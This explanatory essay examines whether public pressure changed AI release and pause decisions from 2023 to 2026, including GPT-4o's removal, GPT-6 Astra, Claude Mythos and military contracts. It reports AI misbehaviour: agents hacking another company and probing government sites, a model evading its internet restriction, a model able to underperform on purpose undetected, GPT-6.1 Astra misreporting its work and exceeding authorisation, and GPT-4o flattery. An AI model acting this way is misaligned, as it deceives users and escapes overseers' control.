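On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested that they had lost working routines, and some said they had lost a companion. When Altman answered questions on Reddit the next day, complaints filled the thread and some people said they had canceled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers, and OpenAI doubled their usage limits for GPT-5.

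Futurism reports that the change of course came within about a day of the launch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to Sunday, three days after the launch, but Altman's answers on Reddit support the earlier date.

Lost income probably explains little of this. Some customers did cancel, but Altman told The Verge a week later that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day and that OpenAI had run out of the chips it needed to serve them. GPT-5 also looked worse than it was because the system that chose which version would answer each question had failed for part of the launch. Altman said the model "seemed way dumber" as a result. That fault could explain some of the anger, though not the grief of people who missed GPT-4o's personality.

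OpenAI (2026) confirmed in January that it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users had asked for more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. The order of events supports this explanation, since OpenAI had removed the model on purpose, no rival did anything relevant in the next day, and the users got what they had asked for.

The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered similar warmth. Thousands of people signed a petition against the decision, but OpenAI kept to the date. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products for the time being.

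The 0.1% figure understates the opposition. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer, so 0.1% of its daily users would probably be several hundred thousand people. Most users also had no access to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Still, a company with limited computing power has good reason to stop running a model that so few people use, and the objectors had less leverage once most other users had moved on.

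The benefit of the six extra months to the public is debatable. Users had time to adapt, and OpenAI said their feedback improved GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-4o was the model most closely associated with flattery. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California alleged that it had encouraged delusions or suicide, and that OpenAI had released it prematurely after rushed testing. If those allegations are right, some of the people most attached to the model were also those most at risk from it, which a count of complaints would not show.

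User criticism can also change what a model does without changing when it is released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a hidden restriction that worsened its answers to requests for help building advanced AI. Developers were furious about the secrecy. Anthropic quickly replaced the restriction with one that tells users their request has been refused or passed to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fable 5 stayed on sale throughout.

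### Reactions on Reddit

These protests might be unusual, since people remember the launches that went badly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, August 2026) compared reactions to many launches, using 668,063 posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit forums about AI. A language model identified which AI systems each post mentioned and classified the post as positive, neutral or negative. The classifications mostly matched those of people who read a sample of 150 posts. The researchers then compared posts from equal periods before and after each release, using only those that mentioned a single model.

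Of the classified posts, 38% were negative and 20% were positive. After GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release. Many users complained that OpenAI had forced them to switch. Such complaints became less common after GPT-5.1 in November, though users were more relieved than enthusiastic. Anthropic's Claude 4 had the best reception, with the negative share down by 10.5 points. It launched alongside the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool that many users had been waiting for.

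The largest change in any topic followed the GPT-4o launch in 2024, when the share of posts about a gap between what users expected and what they got rose by 19.4 percentage points. OpenAI had demonstrated a fluent voice assistant on stage, and users wanted to know why they could not use it. They perceived a delay because OpenAI had announced features before they were ready.

Yet the complaints did not make OpenAI release the voice assistant on time. In June 2024 it postponed the first small trial by a month, saying the model needed to get better at refusing certain content, and most paying customers had to wait until September. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product for months despite complaints from a large audience, though customers might have waited longer without those complaints.

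The most negative reaction was to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Posts that mentioned only R1 rose from 119 to 2,253. Many came from people who could not get through because DeepSeek had too few computers to meet demand, a shortage that pressure to hurry would not have fixed.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not test whether any company changed its plans because of these posts. Reddit users are also more technically minded than most customers, and the periods the study compared, which averaged 104 days for Google, could be long enough to hide a brief reaction. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025 while ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users, so Reddit sentiment would have been a poor predictor of sales.

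### Waiting for GPT-6 Astra, 2026

OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, starting with organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said that day that wider access would follow "over the coming days". Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, also wrote that the process would take a few days, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the Italian site TuttoTech.

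Subscribers complained anyway, especially those on the Pro plan, who paid at least $100 a month and were used to getting new models on the first day. Altman apologised for the "messy rollout". Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that one user asked whether "soon" meant tomorrow, the weekend or the following week. Altman said he hoped subscribers could have the model that weekend but could not promise it.

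OpenAI offered paying customers a "banked reset", a saved refresh of their usage allowance, for each day they went without Astra, starting on 3 September. It did not immediately say which allowance it meant. Some users were delighted, and one said they would now happily wait a week or two, according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. The offer made some customers more patient, but it also gave OpenAI a small financial reason to hurry, since each day of delay now meant giving customers more computing power.

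Pro and Business customers started getting Astra a day after the announcement, and customers on the $20 Plus plan followed a few hours later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. OpenAI had warned that it "could take a few days" to reach all Plus and Business users, as quoted in *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month*.

The complaints could therefore have brought access forward by a few days at most, and they may not have changed the date at all, since access on the second day is consistent with what OpenAI had promised before anyone complained. The team may have sped up after Altman refused to promise access for the weekend, or he may have refused only because he did not want to disappoint people twice.

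OpenAI gave two other reasons for staging the release. Astra was its first model to reach what it calls a critical level of hacking ability, and a spokesperson said that such a large model needed a lot of computing power, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Computing power was so short in September that OpenAI had to stop accepting new Pro subscribers because of the demand for Astra, as Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Pauses ChatGPT Pro Signups Due To GPT-6 Astra Server Strain* (2026) reported. It reopened the $200 plan to new customers on 29 September.

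Customers on the Plus plan also got less than they had asked for. They could use Astra for programming and longer tasks, but not in the ordinary chat window. When OpenAI upgraded that window on 7 October, it gave them a different model, GPT-6 Sol, and used Astra only for the more expensive Pro option. A month of complaints had not lifted the restriction, which suggests that computing power mattered more to OpenAI than the complaints.

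### Which dates moved

| Case | Who pressed | What changed | Reported effect on testing | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Rivals, investors and the press | Possibly announced three months early | Reviewers overruled | Rivalry |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | OpenAI's executives | Launched a day before Google's event | Squeezed into a week | Rivalry for attention |
| o3, 2025 | Rivals | No known change of date | Days instead of months | Rivalry |
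| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users | Withdrawn after three days | None | User complaints |
| GPT-4o removal, 2025 | Users | Retired six months later | None | User complaints |
| GPT-6 Astra access, 2026 | Subscribers | A few days at most | None known | Computing power and safety |

The two GPT-4o reversals are the clearest evidence that public criticism changed a date. In both cases, users objected to OpenAI's decision and the company reversed it within days, with no rival's launch to explain the change. But the criticism made OpenAI withdraw an update sooner and keep an old model longer, not release a new model before it was ready. OpenAI could reverse both decisions easily because it still had a working version to go back to, whereas to release an unfinished model sooner, a company has to do more work or cut testing.

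The effects of publicity and rivalry are harder to separate for Bard and GPT-4o. If nobody had reported on Microsoft's event in February 2023, Google would have had little reason to announce Bard the day before, but it would still have wanted a chatbot by March. Similarly, OpenAI would have wanted to release GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 even if no reporters had attended Google's conference, though probably not in such a hurry that week. Competition may therefore explain why both companies acted that season, and publicity why they chose those exact days, but even a few days can matter a great deal when the whole safety test takes a week.

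Users also notice some faults more easily than others. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets give companies more reason to prevent accidents with their products than catastrophes that harm outsiders. Anyone who used GPT-4o in April 2025 could see that it flattered them, but subscribers waiting for Astra had no way to tell whether it might help someone break into a hospital's computers. They would have had no reason to cancel over a test that OpenAI had skipped.

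## Pressure to hold AI models back

Outsiders usually learn that an unreleased model is dangerous only if its developer tells them. Much of the alarm about AI in 2026 therefore began with companies' own announcements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the demand for government action to three of them: Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model on 7 April, its call on 4 June for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had hacked other companies. When a company announces a danger and a delay on the same day, the alarm that follows cannot have caused the delay, though the company may have expected that alarm.

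### Claude Mythos Preview

The press knew about Mythos before Anthropic announced it. Fortune reported in March 2026, after a data leak, that the company had a new and more powerful model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On 7 April Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the general public because hackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, the first time it had done so for a model that most customers could not buy (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). It gave the model to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations including Amazon Web Services, to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

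Most of the alarm about Mythos came after this decision and so cannot have caused it. The leak may have hurried the announcement, but outsiders learned little from it that they could have used to demand that Anthropic withhold the model. Anthropic may still have expected to be blamed if a general release led to a wave of hacking.

By mid-April, White House officials were negotiating to use Mythos in the federal government, even though the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The two sides had fallen out because Anthropic would not let the military use its software unconditionally. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic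 expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials cited security and computing capacity. The concern about capacity may have been partly self-interested, since federal agencies using Mythos would share Anthropic's computers with those companies.

On 2 June, Anthropic said it would widen access to about 200 organisations, going further than the plan officials had opposed (9to5Mac, 2026). It is unclear whether the White House had changed its mind by then. At most, its opposition delayed this wider access by about five weeks, and there is no sign that it influenced the original decision to withhold the model.

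A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but different safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that Anthropic had said in April that broader access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

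The order of events fits that explanation, since the condition came first and the safeguards came before the release. But "good enough" is a loose threshold for release. A company that wanted to start selling could decide a few weeks early that its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

### Whether the warning was marketing

Gary Marcus, who had also criticised Galactica, thought the sequence was a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described it as "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning, and that the model was no longer considered too dangerous just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Nolan adds that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares just over a week before it released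 Fable 5.

The charge that Anthropic profited from the warning is plausible, but the evidence that it exaggerated the danger in order to profit is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a network from beginning to end. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws before the public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model. Mozilla was a partner in the programme, but it had no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own browser.

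Marcus also describes Fable 5 as the withheld model with "some guardrails" added, and the dispute is about those guardrails. Anthropic said at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any help from the weaker model, so most customers would hardly notice the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they could greatly hinder someone trying to break into a computer network.

Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic less than a complete delay would have, because Glasswing partners still paid to use it. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text), and later charged Fable 5 customers $10. A company short of computing power might well prefer a few customers at a high price to many at a low one, so scarcity could have contributed to the decision without Anthropic deceiving anyone. Not all investors thought the warnings were good for business. Axios reported in August that some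 of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about doom, while another considered the warnings credible.

### What early access for defenders could achieve

If restricting a model to defenders does little good, the marketing charge becomes more persuasive. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of restriction as a race between an attacker and a defender over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each week, a player who attempts a step succeeds with probability κ, which is higher with a better AI model. A step therefore takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the expected time for a whole sequence is the sum of the averages for its steps.

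Landolt and colleagues estimated κ for each step and each model. For Mythos, the attacker's two steps had probabilities of 0.31 and 0.26, which gives 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same arithmetic to a single flaw, using their figures for Mythos and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the full model, it leaves out attackers who work backwards from a published patch.

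| Who has Mythos | Attacker ready after | Defender ships patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it doubles the attackers' lead from about a week and a half to three weeks because defenders have more steps to complete. Defenders get ahead if only they have it.

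The developer in the model chooses how many weeks, W, to keep attackers waiting. It maximises the defenders' welfare minus cW, where c is the developer's cost per week of delay. With two flaws, the best choice for Mythos was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the typical best choice was 12 weeks. Early access for defenders was the best policy in at least 80% of the simulations for every pair of successive models Landolt and colleagues tested.

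Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. That does not show the release was too early, because the 24-week figure depends heavily on c, for which there was no public data. Landolt and colleagues chose a value in the range where the answer was neither to release immediately nor to wait indefinitely. Their estimates of κ came from five simulated experts, all versions of an OpenAI model given test results and asked for opinions. The paper's model also leaves out rival developers and safeguards, so it cannot represent Fable 5, which was supposed to give the public most of Mythos Preview's abilities without giving attackers the dangerous ones. It still offers a reason to restrict access that is unrelated to publicity.

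### OpenAI's first pause and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first delay of the summer followed an accident rather than a test result. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped research runs in which models could run code or use internet-connected tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

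Some people in the industry credited these pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed it. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. When OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses, an anonymous commentator whom many take to be an OpenAI researcher asked whether this was a "success story" for the petition (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

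The petition could not have prompted OpenAI's first restrictions, because they came before it. B360's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* describes the petition as a response to the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had begun restricting its research immediately after its own accident. OpenAI also endorsed the petition within hours of its publication, and Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the wording.

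The petition could have influenced how long OpenAI kept the restrictions, or how it described them. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that when the company announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it said it was "pacing model development", using the petition's word. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had shown how urgent they were.

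Staff may have had more influence by leaving than by signing. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety charity Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior safety staff had recently left. But much of this pressure was probably technical judgement, since researchers who had seen the agents' behaviour for themselves had reason to worry without reading about it in newspapers.

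OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August it concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous models. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pause development then until it had better safeguards. Press coverage of the slowdown dates from the same day, according to OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), so the coverage did not prompt the finding.

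OpenAI had written most of this rule in 2023, so pressure in August 2026 isn't needed to explain why the company slowed down. Publicity may still have made the rule harder to ignore. Companies can rewrite such promises, as Anthropic did in February when it softened its commitment to pause. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that August, but weakening the rule in the month it first applied, while the press was still writing about Hugging Face, would have looked very bad.

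Anthropic's behaviour suggests that publicity affected the announcements of pauses more than the pauses themselves. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new safety report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called it a positive sign. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents it had reported in late July. Nolan thought the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety.

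OpenAI used the delay for safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 56% of attempts at a test inspired by the July accident, the older model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. Some of this improvement came from research that had begun long before August, so the delay accounts for only part of it.

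OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that when testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised simulated attacks. These findings would have been good reasons to wait longer if public alarm had been setting the date, but subscribers were impatient for the model and OpenAI had decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

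### The climate in September

The argument about slowing down reached a much larger audience ten days later, over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, when Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. A leading researcher had recently resigned from Anthropic, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* links the chief executives' sudden agreement to that resignation.

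Investors were alarmed at first. Several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), while shares in the security company CrowdStrike rose by nearly 14%. Gene Munster, an investor, thought the sellers had overreacted. He compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200, because in his view neither the companies nor the United States could risk letting rivals get ahead.

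President Trump opposed any slowdown. He called the idea that AI might destroy the world a "hoax", and later that month told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. OpenAI went against the president's stated wishes when it held back a model at the end of the month.

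Most of the public disagreed with Trump. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the view was common in both parties, held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far too small to affect the main result.

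OpenAI could not have been responding to this poll when it called off GPT-6.1 Astra. The interviews ended on the day of that announcement, and AP-NORC published the results on 8 October. The company could have known public opinion from earlier surveys, such as the one CBS News had published ten days before the cancellation. It is less clear whether public opinion would have harmed OpenAI. Trump had not changed his mind about AI even though only 31% of adults approved of his handling of it.

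### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction during training and used a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reported, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. That day it also revealed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer, although officials said the agents had obtained no private information. A few hours after the second disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models.

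OpenAI announced the wider pause a few hours after the bad news, so publicity could have been a cause, but that is very little time to read the coverage and stop the company's most expensive work. OpenAI had known about the training incident for five days and probably planned the disclosure and the pause together. It may have expected the news to be received better if it could say that it had already acted. It had also restricted its research immediately after the July accident, before anyone had organised a petition.

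OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the following Monday. This model was not involved in the incident of 20 September, and the company gave separate reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond what users had authorised, sometimes carrying on with a task without asking for permission and trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

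Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described these faults as one side of a trade-off. OpenAI had been trying to fix "model laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but a model that works harder to get around obstacles may also get around a limit that its user meant it to respect. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI planned to train the same base model further instead of releasing it.

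Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standard, but she described the shortfall in words and gave no score it needed to reach. This makes the decision harder to check than OpenAI's August decision on GPT-6 Astra, when the company could cite a level it had defined years earlier.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. By some measures, the new model was more dangerous than anything OpenAI had sold before. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it reached the Critical level for hacking and was the company's first public model to reach the High level for helping to develop other AI. OpenAI extended its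 monitoring and tightened its filters to compensate. The company was evidently willing to release a very capable model only seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so a general fear of headlines about dangerous AI does not explain the cancellation.

### Other explanations for the cancellation

A shortage of computing power may have been one reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. OpenAI had already stopped accepting new Pro subscribers because of the shortage, and a better model would have attracted more. It reopened its $200 plan the day after it called off GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was much cheaper to use, beating GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity. A company short of computing power could reasonably have skipped an expensive model and waited for a cheaper one.

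However, no report gives a running cost for GPT-6.1 Astra, and it might have replaced the older Astra without needing any more computers. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, so it could probably serve another new model. Safety measures also use scarce computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing needed to run it. A shortage could therefore make safety work slower and more expensive, and a delay might result from both the shortage and the safety work.

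Public relations is harder to rule out. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the campaign for a slowdown a "ninja move" that might serve both safety and commercial interests. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent testing but objected to limits that the leading AI companies negotiated among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective", he wrote. Both were talking about slowing the whole industry, which could protect the leaders from smaller competitors. Cancelling one of its own models gave OpenAI no such protection, especially as Anthropic launched a new model the same day.

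The cancellation would have been an odd publicity stunt. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an event the company had used in earlier years to show off new models. OpenAI chose to tell developers that its next flagship misled people about its own work. If it had wanted only to look careful, it could have praised its safety tests and quietly moved the launch to November, since it had not yet announced a date. But OpenAI was already in the news for its agents' behaviour, and a reputation for caution might have been worth more to it that week than another product.

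Ordinary quality control explains the decision at least as well as any of these. A business that asks an AI agent to update its accounts needs to know whether the agent has done so. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product even if it never endangers anyone, and most customers would have preferred to keep the older model. Altman's remark that the model was only slightly worse on some safety tests fits this explanation, because a company has little reason to replace a product with one that is even slightly less reliable.

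### How much the pressure mattered

| Delay | Company found the problem | Company acted | Public learned of it | Publicity beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld | By early April | By 7 April | 7 April | A leak in March |
| First OpenAI pause | July | Immediately after the break-in | 21 July (the break-in) | Alarm over Mythos |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed | 7 August | 7 August | 7 August | Coverage of the July break-in |
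| Second OpenAI pause | 20 September | Stopped one run that day, paused others by 25 September | 25 September | Calls for a slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | Date unpublished | By 28 September | 28 September | The second pause, polls and Florida's lawsuit |

In every case, the company had already found a problem of its own that gave it adequate reason to wait. Publicity about AI in general grew all year, so later delays followed more coverage than earlier ones, whether or not the coverage had any effect. Several releases also went ahead despite the general alarm. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after calling for a worldwide pause mechanism, and OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra while most Americans wanted slower development.

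Public pressure probably accompanied, but did not cause, the decision to hold back Mythos Preview and the first OpenAI pause. If nobody had written about AI that spring, Anthropic would still have had a model that was unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI would still have had agents that had attacked another company. The second pause is similar enough to the first that the same explanation is likely, though five days passed before OpenAI announced it.

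Pressure more plausibly made GPT-6.1 Astra easier to cancel, because the model was a marginal case and OpenAI had no published score that would have settled the matter. Investors and customers might ordinarily have asked why the company was falling behind, but in late September they had just heard the heads of both leading companies argue for going more slowly, so a delay was less embarrassing than usual. That could change a release date. In the worked example, if the waiting cost falls from 1 unit a week to 0.5, the developer tests for four weeks instead of three, even though the risk of an error is the same.

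OpenAI's statements provide some direct evidence for this. When it announced the cancellation, a spokesperson said that people wanted to know that AI was being developed safely, and that this began with what companies like OpenAI did, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The spokesperson also promised to work with Florida, whose attorney general was asking a court to stop the company's releases. OpenAI was clearly aware of its audience, but it would probably have said much the same if the test results alone had decided the matter.

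Public announcements may also have made it easier for each company to wait by showing what its rival was doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm is more willing to stop if it can see that the other has stopped. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other had paused some training, but neither knew how much the other was still doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

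If pressure was the deciding factor in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it probably did the public little harm. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. They could use the existing one in the meantime, and the model they got was cheaper. The benefit of waiting is harder to estimate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-6.1 Astra misled its users or what it might have done without their permission.

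## Public pressure on military AI

A company cannot stop military work by refusing it, because the armed forces can go to another supplier. Protesters have more influence over the supplier than over the military, since the supplier's engineers can resign and its subscribers can cancel. Pressure may therefore change who builds a military system, or on what terms, without changing when the armed forces get it.

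### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues by email not to mention AI when they announced the contract, because it would be "red meat to the media". The New York Times published the email in May 2018.

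The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

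Pressure clearly caused this decision, since Google had found no fault in the technology and Greene cited the backlash. Most of it came from staff, who had begun arguing about the contract before Gizmodo's story. The coverage, however, made the argument harder for executives to contain.

Google worked on Maven until its contract ended, and other companies took over, chiefly the software company Palantir. Losing Google's engineers may have slowed the project temporarily, but there is no known delay. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

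Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, so the 2018 protest had kept it out of some weapons work for less than seven years. Two of its senior executives cited global competition for leadership in AI to explain the new principles. That summer, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

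### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in private. The Pentagon started using the company's model Claude in March 2025 and demanded that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

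Public pressure does not explain these limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company's contracts had never covered either use. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

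The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It also feared that a company able to build restrictions into a model could use them to block a military operation. Amodei replied that the two limits had not so far delayed the military's use of Claude.

He published his refusal on 26 February 2026, the day before a Pentagon deadline. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. The label barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

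Publicity seems to have made the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic harsher. An internal Pentagon memorandum cited the company's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the supply chain risk label was illegal and that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic would probably have lost the work even if it had kept quiet, because neither side would give way on the two limits.

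On 25 September a second court, an appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon and upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that what mattered under the law was the company's conduct, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) discussed the request.

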